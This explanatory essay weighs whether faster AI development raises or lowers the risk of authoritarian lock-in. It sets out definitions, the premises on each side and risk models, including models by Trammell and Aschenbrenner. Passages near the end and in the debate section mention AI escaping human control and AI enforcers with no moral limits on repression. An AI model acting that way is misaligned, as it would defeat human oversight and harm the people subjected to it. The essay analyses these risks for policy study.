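# Does Faster AI Development Reduce or Increase the Risk of Authoritarian Lock-in?

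## What authoritarian lock-in means, and what faster means

Authoritarian lock-in is authoritarian rule that is very likely to last for a very long time and is almost impossible to reverse. Many dictators have wanted such lasting power. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could provide it by doing the work of the soldiers, police and officials rulers now depend on, any of whom may one day refuse to cooperate. Whether faster AI development makes this outcome more or less likely is disputed.

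People who favor speed argue that AI surveillance is spreading anyway, and that free societies are safer if they get the strongest systems before dictatorships do. Their opponents argue that a permanent dictatorship would need advanced AI, so faster development brings the danger closer and leaves less time to prepare. The two camps disagree about facts, such as whether AI helps rulers more than it helps the people who resist them, and they often mean different things by the same words. Some writers use "lock-in" for a dictatorship that would last millions of years, while others use it for any dictatorship that is hard to remove. Similarly, a policy that makes AI "faster" in one sense can make it slower in another.

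### Leaders, regimes and types of rule

An authoritarian regime is a government whose leaders cannot be voted out in free and fair elections. A totalitarian regime is an authoritarian one that also tries to control most of what its subjects do, say and believe, usually through a single party and an official ideology. Stalin's Soviet Union was totalitarian, while many military juntas have been only authoritarian. Lock-in does not require totalitarian methods. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), points out that a ruler who could design subjects who would never rebel would have no reason to watch them.

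A dictatorship often outlasts its dictator. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records when each of 280 autocratic regimes began and ended between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime as the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group the leaders come from and who can influence them. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before someone ousted them, and regimes lasted about twice as long. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes brought down the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than one leadership change in four therefore led to democracy.

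These measures can give very different results for the same country, as in Iran. The Pahlavi shahs ruled from 1925 until the revolution of 1979, and a clerical regime has ruled since. On February 28, 2026, Israeli and American airstrikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba took over a week later. In July, the Islamic Republic was still in place, although Iranians did not know where their new leader was (Hafezi and McDowall 2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*). Under Geddes and colleagues' counting rules, Iran has had five autocratic leaders, two regimes and one unbroken century of autocracy.

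Authoritarian lock-in means that authoritarian rule can no longer be replaced by accountable government. It does not require any single regime to last. If generals replaced Iran's clerics, a party replaced the generals, and so on without end, Iranians would still never be able to vote their rulers out. Research on how long regimes survive is therefore only partly relevant to lock-in. A technology could even shorten the life of each regime and still make authoritarian rule more permanent, if it helped the next strongman more than it helped democrats. The fall of the Shah ended a regime but not authoritarian rule in Iran. In Tunisia, a transition to accountable government did begin in 2011. After the dictator Zine Ben Ali fled, soldiers and civilians who had backed him cooperated to move the country toward democracy.

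### Two definitions of lock-in

By the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". His book *The precipice* (Ord, 2020), about threats to humanity's whole future, sorts catastrophes by whether they lock in a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world where civilization survives in a terrible form. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he described one such form, a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime has gained global power.

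*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in by uncertainty instead. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make extremely long-lived institutions feasible. It counts a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before that time and much less afterward, so that far fewer outcomes still have a real chance of happening. The uncertainty is that of an imaginary observer who knows far more than we do and has seen how millions of civilizations like ours turned out, but who still cannot predict things like the weather.

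Suppose this observer puts the chance that most people will live under authoritarian rule in the year 3000 at 30 percent before some event and 97 percent after it. The event locked in authoritarian rule. If the chance had instead dropped to 1 percent, the event would have locked authoritarian rule out, which is also a lock-in.

The definitions differ on cases where somebody could change things but never will. Suppose a dictator could call free elections at any time but is certain not to. On a strict reading of Ord's definition, the country is not locked in, because change is possible. MacAskill thinks cases like this are among the central ones the word should cover. Finnveden and colleagues make the related complaint that applying Ord's definition requires first deciding whose options count, which is hard if, say, a regime's guardians are machines built to dislike certain changes.

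Their own definition has problems too. They concede that it does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's opinions forever from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to a good argument. It is also vague, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable". And under this definition, a lock-in can happen long before the locked-in thing exists. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The winner's form of government might change a great deal later, but the long-run odds would have shifted on the day it won. If so, the decisive moment for authoritarian lock-in could pass while the country still holds elections.

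For the politics of AI, it seems best to combine the high probability in Finnveden and colleagues' definition with Ord's idea that people under the regime have almost no way out. Neither definition sets a minimum duration. Finnveden and colleagues have at least millions of years in mind, and Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* describes things staying in place "plausibly for billions of years". A dictatorship likely to last a thousand years would be long enough to count as lock-in for everyone alive when it began.

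### How entrenchment differs from lock-in

Entrenchment is a rise in a regime's chance of surviving each year, with removal still possible. Researchers usually measure it with the hazard rate, the chance that a regime collapses in a given year if it has not already done so. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, about 13 percent of military regimes and 2 percent of monarchies collapsed each year. If those rates held steady, a military regime would have a 25 percent chance of lasting ten years, and a monarchy 82 percent.

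Even a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, roughly the rate for monarchies, is nowhere near lock-in. A regime with a steady 2 percent chance of falling each year has about a 13 percent chance of lasting a century and about a one in 600 million chance of lasting a thousand years. To have even odds of lasting a thousand years, it would need a hazard rate of roughly 0.07 percent, about a thirtieth as high. Real hazard rates change over time, and an average combines strong regimes with weak ones, so these figures only give a sense of scale. But they suggest that a technology could make dictatorships much harder to remove without making them close to permanent.

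Entrenchment can grow into lock-in if a regime uses each safe period to secure a longer one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government are secure for 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure 40 more. If each step succeeds with a probability of 95 percent, the regime has about a 60 percent chance of completing ten steps and lasting 10,230 years. If every step secured only ten years at the same 95 percent, the chance of lasting that long would be practically zero. The 60 percent figure therefore depends on the assumption that each period is twice as long as the last, and past rulers who secured a decade have not generally been able to keep doubling it.

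### One country or the whole world

Rivals' actions are the most important thing a single country cannot control by itself. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and ended because Germany lost a war. Karnofsky lists what has kept past rulers from freezing their societies, including death, the turnover of generations and the difficulty of monitoring everyone. He judges that technology could remove most of these obstacles, but thinks it is least likely to remove competition between societies.

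National lock-in is authoritarian rule that is very likely to last within one country's borders. Global lock-in is such rule over the whole world, with no outside state left to defeat the regime or show its subjects another way of living. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think that a global government with AI to help it and no competitors could last for an extremely long time. National lock-in is harder to sustain, but in MacAskill's account it could last indefinitely if the country went on to dominate the world, or if it could reliably hold on to its share of world power, for instance because defending territory had become much easier than attacking it.

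A world government could become a dictatorship through elite capture, in which a small group gains control of an institution or technology meant to serve, or answer to, many people. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that international bodies set up to stop the misuse of dangerous technologies would centralize power, and that totalitarian actors could then take them over. Elite capture can also happen inside a democracy or a company.

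### Three test cases

North Korea is deeply entrenched but not locked in, although it is the obvious candidate for a lock-in that has already happened. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, through two successions from father to son. According to the same 80,000 Hours overview, all past totalitarian regimes eventually gave way, but North Korea's has not yet done so. It is unclear whether North Korea meets Ord's definition, because ordinary North Koreans can change almost nothing, but Kim Jong Un could change a lot, and so could stronger states such as China or the United States. North Korea more clearly fails to meet the definition of Finnveden and colleagues. Few informed observers would claim to know how the northern half of Korea will be governed in the year 3000, and the founding of the regime does not seem to have narrowed the possibilities much.

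Lock-in depends on how likely a regime is to last, not on how long it actually lasts. A dynasty that rules for a thousand years was never locked in if it survived six rebellions by luck, because an observer at its founding would have expected it to fall. It is also possible for a regime that was locked in by any reasonable measure to fall to an event that had one chance in ten thousand.

A constitution that guarantees free elections forever is harder to judge. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting. Such a constitution would lock in voters' power to dismiss their rulers and leave most other features of the future open. This is lock-in without authoritarian rule, and Karnofsky, who finds lock-in scary by default, allows that locking in protections for human rights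 could be good. But elections are locked in only if something stops voters from abolishing them, and Finnveden and colleagues note that protecting an open system might take some of the same procedures as locking in a closed one. Whoever controls those procedures would be an obvious target for elite capture.

### Four meanings of faster

"Faster AI" usually means that AGI arrives earlier. Calls to slow down are usually about the date of AGI or of a later milestone. In July 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

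"Faster" can also mean a shorter dangerous stage, the period when AI is already strong enough to help somebody take or keep power but the laws, institutions and technical safeguards against this are not yet ready. The length of this stage and its start date affect risk differently, because some danger builds up with time spent exposed and some comes from the change itself. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) separates the time until AGI is available from any deliberate pause before people put it to wide use. In many of Bostrom's models, the best course is to hurry toward AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This distinction also applies to lock-in, but his preferred timing does not carry over, because his models weigh deaths from disease and aging against the risk of an AI catastrophe and do not include authoritarian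 rule.

A third possibility is that people want one country to develop AI faster than another. They then want a larger lead, which is the time by which one country's or company's best AI is ahead of a rival's. Karnofsky thinks that being a few months ahead in developing AI that automates science could amount to being several centuries ahead in technology. A lead can grow without anyone speeding up if the rival slows down, and it can stay the same if everyone speeds up together.

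Finally, governments can adopt AI more quickly. A police force that buys existing face-recognition cameras counts as faster in this sense even if research has stopped. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that democratic governments, too, have significantly increased their investment in AI surveillance. Courts, election offices and armies can also adopt AI, and quicker adoption by an election office may not affect the risk of lock-in the same way as quicker adoption by a secret police force.

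A hypothetical case shows how these meanings can differ. A democracy expects to build AGI in 2032, a year before its authoritarian rival, and its safeguards against a seizure of power will be ready in 2034. The government pays for a crash program and gets AGI in 2030, but the rival steals the design and catches up within six months, and the safeguards still arrive in 2034. The program has made AI faster if that means reaching AGI sooner, but not if it means getting through the dangerous stage sooner, since the democracy now spends four years in that stage instead of two. Its lead has also shrunk from a year to at most six months. If the police in both countries keep buying cameras at the same rate as before, the speed of adoption has not changed.

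## The arguments for and against speed, premise by premise

No author makes the full case for or against speed as a way to protect freedom, but several writers' claims combine into one argument on each side.

### The argument for speed

1. Surveillance-based control is making authoritarian rule harder to overturn.
2. A point is coming after which reversal, the replacement of authoritarian rule by accountable government, is very unlikely.
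3. Faster AI progress helps free societies and citizens more than it helps authoritarian rulers.
4. The people who gain power from faster progress stay accountable to everyone else.
5. Slowing down would be worse, because either only free societies would slow down or somebody would have to force the rest to.

If all five premises are true, free societies should develop AI quickly. The first two create a deadline. Without the second, surveillance would only entrench dictatorships, and a free country could safely wait. The third and fourth concern who benefits from speed, and the fifth rules out waiting.

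Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a short version of this case in the Washington Post in July 2024. He wrote that the world would get either an AI that the United States and its allies shape and share, or one that authoritarian governments use to "cement and expand their power" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*), and he saw "no third option". *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (Axios, 2024) reports that he expected authoritarian governments with the best AI to make companies hand over user data and to find new ways to spy on their own citizens. "Cement" could describe entrenchment as well as lock-in, so his essay supports the second premise only weakly.

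**Surveillance.** The first premise is prominent in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the maker of the Claude models. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine face recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human watchers could not manage. The paper adds that China's exports of these tools have already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

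Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, describes a point of no return for dictatorship in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He imagines a dictator who has programmed robot soldiers and police to obey him perfectly, and whose AI systems use near-perfect lie detection to check every citizen for disloyalty. Such a ruler would face "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions".

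In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also worries about a race between countries. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leading country might extend its lead until no other country could catch up. Amodei wants to make sure that no authoritarian country gains such a lead. He also thinks that, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, several powers with equally strong AI could hold one another in check while each repressed its own population, which would be national lock-in in several places at once.

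**Who gains from speed.** Amodei qualifies the third premise most. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to inherently favor democracy, and that better propaganda and surveillance might even help autocrats. His optimism depends on democracies having the strongest systems. They could then offer people everywhere information and AI services that dictators cannot block. One of his examples is an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, available on every dissident's phone.

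To get there, he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of AI chips, expand its AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its AI to become militarily superior, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. If everything went well, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the advantage democracies had when the Cold War ended.

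Estimates differ on how much a lead would be worth. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The ground war took 100 hours, and the coalition lost 292 people while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks even a lead of a few months might be decisive. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, by contrast, argues that neither side is likely to gain a lead large enough for dominance.

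**Accountability.** Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei takes the fourth premise for granted. Aschenbrenner expects that anyone who controls superintelligence will feel a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition, and hopes that the American constitutional tradition will hold. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies, including his own, further down. He argues that AI tools need so few operators that a democratic government could use them to get around the laws meant to stop soldiers and spies from turning on their own citizens.

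Amodei's remedy is for democracies to use AI for defense in every way that does not make them more like their autocratic rivals, which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. By June 2026 he was also asking for a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and for limits on the government's bulk purchases of citizens' data from private companies. He wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI. So in his version of the argument, the fourth premise will be true only if people pass laws to secure it.

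The same problem arises when governments adopt AI faster. In January 2026 the Pentagon required its staff to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, warns in a blog post, *The 30-Day problem*, that democracies that give up their checks to keep pace could lose their system of government even if they win the AI race. She thinks they can move faster and keep their checks, for instance by having legislators set broad limits within which expert bodies decide quickly.

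**The consequences of slowing down.** The fifth premise combines two claims that are in tension. The first is that nobody could enforce a slowdown. Amodei calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for building powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every democracy stopped, the autocracies would continue.

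Aschenbrenner finds an international safety treaty "fanciful" for a related reason. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals and still have thousands of warheads each, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI brings complete military dominance, a country could gain that dominance by breaking the treaty with a secret crash program.

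The second claim is that somebody could enforce a slowdown, and that the power to do so would be the danger. An authority able to find and shut down AI projects anywhere in the world would need extensive surveillance and the power to overrule governments. 80,000 Hours raised this worry about international bodies. Evidence that a treaty would fail supports the first claim but weakens the second, because a body that cannot enforce a ban would be of little use to a world dictator.

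Another argument for speed applies even without rivals. James Pethokoukis, in his newsletter *Faster, Please!*, compares technological progress to climbing a ladder with some dangerous rungs, where a slower climber spends longer on each of those rungs. He takes the idea from a formal model by Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell, which concerns human extinction and equally permanent losses of welfare, and applies it to AI.

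### The argument against speed

(a) Advanced AI would remove what has ended authoritarian regimes until now.

(b) Faster development brings that power sooner and leaves less time to prepare for it.

(c) A slowdown is possible without control comparable to the control it is supposed to prevent.

If these premises are true, hurrying creates the worst tool of repression before anyone has safeguards against it, and there is an acceptable alternative to hurrying.

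**What has ended regimes.** Some of the clearest statements of the first premise come from people who want democracies to race. Amodei points out that the people who carry out a dictator's orders often have limits to how inhumane they will be. An AI system might have none. Anthropic makes the same point about human enforcers. Writers at Forethought, a research nonprofit, warn that a small group could use AI to seize power in an established democracy, so a democracy that wins the race could still be taken over from within.

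The two arguments therefore share a fear, but they can differ on when the danger begins. If existing technology, such as cameras and phone tracking, is enough to make a dictatorship almost irreversible, then holding back AGI would not stop the process, and free countries would have reason to hurry. If it takes robot armies and AI officials, then no dictatorship can become almost irreversible until somebody builds the necessary AI, and a faster race brings that date closer for everyone. Aschenbrenner describes the second case, since his dictator needs superintelligence to make the dictatorship permanent. He still favors a race because he expects China to try to build superintelligence whatever the United States does.

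**Time to prepare.** In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress roughly a century of technological change into a decade, while courts, legislatures and treaties keep working at their usual speed. They mainly recommend starting to prepare early. Amodei has the same worry about the US Congress, which can take several years to pass a law. He writes that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses.

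The preparations he lists show why time could matter. For example, he wants courts or a legal panel to be able to switch off autonomous weapons, or engineers to train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate authority. People have to write such laws and build and test the mechanisms before a government has a drone army.

Delay helps only if people use it well. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collects the usual objections to slowing down. One is that safety work may be most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, in which case an early delay would gain little. Another is that slowing down now might only make progress faster later. She disagrees with many of these objections but says she has no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research.

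**Slowing down without control.** Grace defends the third premise most directly. She thinks people are misled when they picture a slowdown as either sabotage or a perfect agreement among all the world's governments. Researchers could agree on when to pause, funders could move money to safer projects, and governments could restrict the supply of computing power. She points out that countries have largely avoided human cloning without an explicit agreement, even though cloning could be valuable. However, she worries that AI might kill everyone, and she does not present slowing down as a defense against dictatorship.

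That is true of many people on this side. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue mainly from the risk of extinction. Their proposed treaty would have inspectors monitor large collections of advanced chips, so it too would require some surveillance. The main dispute about the third premise is whether that resembles the surveillance of citizens.

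The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that racing for AI leadership is against American national security interests, whatever one thinks of its ethics. He thinks nobody yet knows how to control AGI, so the winner of the race would not control the AGI it built.

The blogger Scott Alexander offers a milder reply to the fifth premise of the argument for speed. In 2022 he raised the fear of losing an arms race as a reason to dislike a slowdown. Later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he agreed that it matters a great deal which side gets the most advanced AI first, but argued that safety measures would have an effect on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". This argument supports safety rules but would not by itself justify a long halt.

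### Wanting a lead and a slower final stage

Few people who want democracies to win also want them to go as fast as possible throughout. Amodei proposes denying China chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, which would give democracies a "buffer" to build powerful AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner wants the leading country to be able to "cash in" part of its lead, perhaps by delaying six months during the most rapid stage of AI progress to check that its systems are safe. He thinks a two-year lead would allow this, but with a two-month lead he expects the United States to rush ahead with no margin for safety.

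Anthropic estimated the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more, and thought that tighter export controls and a crackdown on Chinese companies that copy American models could extend it to 12 to 24 months.

A hypothetical case shows how this differs from simple speed. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and expects to have AGI in 2029. Chip controls then delay China by another 18 months, extending the lead to two years. The United States spends one of those years on extra safety work and builds AGI in 2030, a year later than it otherwise would have but with its original lead doubled to a year. Someone who wants a later AGI and someone who wants a larger lead could both support the policy. It fails both of them if the controls do not work, or if the United States refuses to use the extra time for safety work.

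Advocates also disagree about what a lead is for. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies strong enough to contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous weapons in return for a share of AI's peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs. This might prevent a global lock-in under China's rulers, but they could still pursue one within China.

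Many on this side also support some restraint. Altman's 2024 essay called for an international body that might resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the release of models that fail safety tests, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe airplane. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks they will go best when the United States is far ahead.

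Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, holds both concerns and would slow the most dangerous AI work while speeding up protective work. He signed a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and a 2025 statement in favor of banning the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, organized both. Bengio also wrote in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023 that advanced AI could concentrate power and threaten democracy, and he proposed a network of publicly funded, nonprofit laboratories in several countries to work on defenses against dangerous AI.

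Some critics doubt that anyone can pursue a lead and caution at the same time. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes such a struggle more likely. Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety whose members think superintelligence is inevitable and so want their own company or country to build it first, safely. A rival may not be able to tell a plan to race now and slow down later from a plan to keep racing.

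### Facts and forecasts

Each of the eight premises mixes claims people can check today with predictions about AI that does not exist yet. The first premise of the argument for speed is the most empirical, because researchers can compare countries that have adopted surveillance technology with countries that have not. The second premise and the claim that AI removes what has ended regimes in the past are mostly forecasts.

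| Premise | What evidence can show now | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surveillance makes authoritarian rule harder to overturn | Its effects so far on protest and on regime survival | Whether the effects grow as AI improves |
| 2. After some point, reversal is very unlikely | How people have ended authoritarian rule in the past | Whether any regime can close all of those routes |
| 3. Faster AI helps free societies more | Who uses today's AI, and for what | Who would gain most from AGI |
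| 4. Those who gain stay accountable | How leaders and insiders have used new powers | Whether checks hold when a ruler needs few helpers |
| 5. Slowing down would be worse | How rivals have responded to earlier limits | Whether they would keep going, and what it would take to stop them |
| (a) AI removes what has ended regimes | What ended past regimes | Whether AI can replace soldiers, police and officials |
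| (b) Speed leaves less time to prepare | How long laws and safeguards take | When AGI arrives, and whether people would use extra time well |
| (c) A slowdown need not be oppressive | How countries have restrained other technologies | Whether similar methods would work on AI |

Part of premise (b) is true by definition. If "faster" means that AGI arrives earlier, then faster development brings its powers sooner. If "faster" means a larger lead for democracies, faster development may not bring those powers sooner, as the chip-control example shows.

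## How the pace of AI enters the total risk

A change in the pace of AI development can lower one kind of risk and raise another. State risk builds up with the time spent in a vulnerable condition, while transition risk comes from making a change, however long one waited before it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calling transition risk "step risk". In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Each day without surgery carries a small chance of death. The surgery carries a larger one, though that chance may fall if the patient waits for a more skillful surgeon.

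For authoritarian lock-in, state risk is the chance each year that some regime uses pre-AGI technology to make its rule nearly permanent. Transition risk is the chance that somebody does so when AGI arrives, for example by using it to take over the government before the law can stop them. The premise that surveillance is already closing off ways to remove dictators concerns state risk, while the premise that hurrying leaves less time to prepare mostly concerns transition risk.

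### A model of waiting

Suppose AGI arrives after T years. In each year before that, the hazard rate of lock-in is h. On arrival there is a one-time chance of lock-in, p(T), which falls if people use the extra years to prepare. Assume also that the danger is over once the world has come through the arrival. The chance of avoiding lock-in altogether is then

exp(−hT) × (1 − p(T)).

The first factor is the chance of avoiding lock-in during the T years before AGI, and the second is the chance of avoiding it when AGI arrives.

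Whether another year of delay raises this chance depends on how quickly p is falling. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, −hT + ln(1 − p(T)), which rises and falls with the original expression. Its rate of change as T grows is −h − p′(T)/(1 − p(T)), where p′(T) is the yearly change in p and is negative if preparation works. Delay therefore helps only if

−p′(T)/(1 − p(T)) > h.

Delay is justified only if a year of preparation raises the chance of a safe arrival by a larger proportion than a year of waiting lowers the chance of getting that far. Any useful preparation therefore justifies delay if there is no state risk (h = 0), and any state risk justifies speed if preparation achieves nothing.

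The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured h or p. Suppose the transition risk is 10 percent if AGI arrives after 10 years and 6 percent if it arrives after 20.

| Yearly chance of lock-in before AGI (h) | Total risk, AGI after 10 years | Total risk, AGI after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 11.8% | 9.7% |
| 0.43% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| 1% | 18.6% | 23.0% |

The two dates are equally risky when h is about 0.43 percent a year. Waiting is safer below that rate, for example at 0.2 percent, and moving faster is safer above it. At 1 percent, ten extra years add roughly ten points of risk, while in this example the preparation removes only about four.

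The date can still matter when the total risk is the same at 10 and 20 years. If p falls smoothly by about 5 percent of its value each year, from 10 percent at year 10 to 6 percent at year 20, the safest date is around year 15 for an h of 0.43 percent, around year 29 for an h of 0.2 percent, and within the first few months for an h of 1 percent. Two people who agree about the benefits of preparation could therefore recommend dates almost thirty years apart if one thinks the present is five times as dangerous as the other does.

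Evidence on h is hard to find because h is the chance that a dictatorship becomes almost impossible to remove, which may never have happened. Researchers can measure how often dictatorships collapse, but that is a different event. The value of p is a forecast about AGI and is no easier to check.

Delay can also raise p, because a dictatorship may build AGI first if only the democracies slow down. If waiting would raise p, the rule always favors speed for the democracies. This is roughly Aschenbrenner's view of the race with China.

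### When danger depends on the level of technology

The waiting model treats AGI as a single event. Pethokoukis's comparison of progress to a ladder with dangerous rungs comes from a broader model, in which danger depends on how advanced technology is as a whole. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In the first version of the paper's model, technology keeps advancing, and each level of technology has its own hazard rate. That rate reflects both dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines.

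The total, called cumulative risk, adds up the hazard rate at each level of technology multiplied by the time the world spends there. It is the integral of δ(A)/Ȧ over all levels A, where δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A and Ȧ is the speed at which technology passes through it. Doubling the speed at a level halves the time spent there and so halves that level's contribution to the total.

Suppose, for instance, that the world must pass through three levels with hazard rates of 1, 3 and 1 percent a year before it reaches a safe one. If it spends four years at each level, the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent. If it spends two years at each, the chance is 9.5 percent. The faster path nearly halves the total risk, but it is more dangerous in the third year because it reaches the 3 percent level after two years instead of four. Someone who compared the paths only in that year would wrongly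 conclude that speed made the world less safe.

This result holds only if the world can reach a safe level. If the hazard rate never falls far enough toward zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually, and a temporary acceleration cannot change that. A permanent halt would not prevent it either, because even a small constant hazard adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If such shocks kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

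The second version adds policy, which gives a reason to expect the world to become safer. A planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. At first the planner gives up nothing, and the hazard rate rises as technology advances. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner spends more on safety and the hazard rate eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Pollution has followed the same pattern in some accounts of economic growth.

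This can prevent catastrophe only if safety spending grows quickly enough. In the model, the parameter γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Under the best policy, civilization has some chance of surviving forever if γ is greater than 1, but catastrophe is certain in the long run if γ is 1 or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

Faster growth reduces risk in two ways under this policy. The world spends less time at each dangerous level, as before. The planner also becomes more careful even before the growth arrives, because a richer future is more worth protecting.

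Their worked example sets today's hazard at about 0.1 percent a year and has it peak around 2050, which gives civilization about a 65 percent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. The leap removes ten years of exposure at roughly 0.1 percent a year, or about 1 percent in total.

### When advancing is itself dangerous

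Some danger comes from discovering or deploying something new, and faster progress does not let the world skip the discovery. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this danger with a yearly hazard rate that rises with the speed of progress, and the parameter ζ (zeta) sets how steeply it rises. When progress doubles in speed, the yearly hazard is multiplied by 2 to the power ζ, but the same amount of progress takes half as many years.

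If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel and pace makes no difference. Doubling the speed cuts the total risk of a given amount of progress by about 29 percent if ζ is 0.5 and raises it by about 41 percent if ζ is 1.5. (Total risk here means cumulative hazard, which is close to probability when the risk is small.) The economist Charles Jones's models of dangerous technology, including AI, in effect assume that ζ is 1. In his "Russian roulette" model, each new development is a pull of the trigger. Stopping early lowers the risk, but taking the same pulls more slowly does not.

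That makes stopping and slowing very different policies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if all the danger comes from advancing, a complete halt is always the safest path because it avoids every later discovery. A slowdown that still ends at the same technology helps only if hurrying makes each step more dangerous, or if people use the extra time well.

A well-chosen policy also changes the threshold. Once the planner has begun spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly safety measures reduce the hazard. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. It is this high partly because they assume that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works that way, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory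 needs its own. They call the effect of speed on transition risk ambiguous, and they do not present this version as a thorough study.

The revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), is more definite about growth in general. It concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive "and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk. Web Smith, in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the revision, takes this as a case against slowing growth at all. But according to one of the passages Smith quotes, the safest growth rate may be finite if rapid experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, and slowing growth would then reduce risk whenever growth exceeds that rate.

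In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies both kinds of risk to the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. In his model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so his results do not measure authoritarian lock-in. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The 75 percent figure comes from an example by the AI Futures Project.

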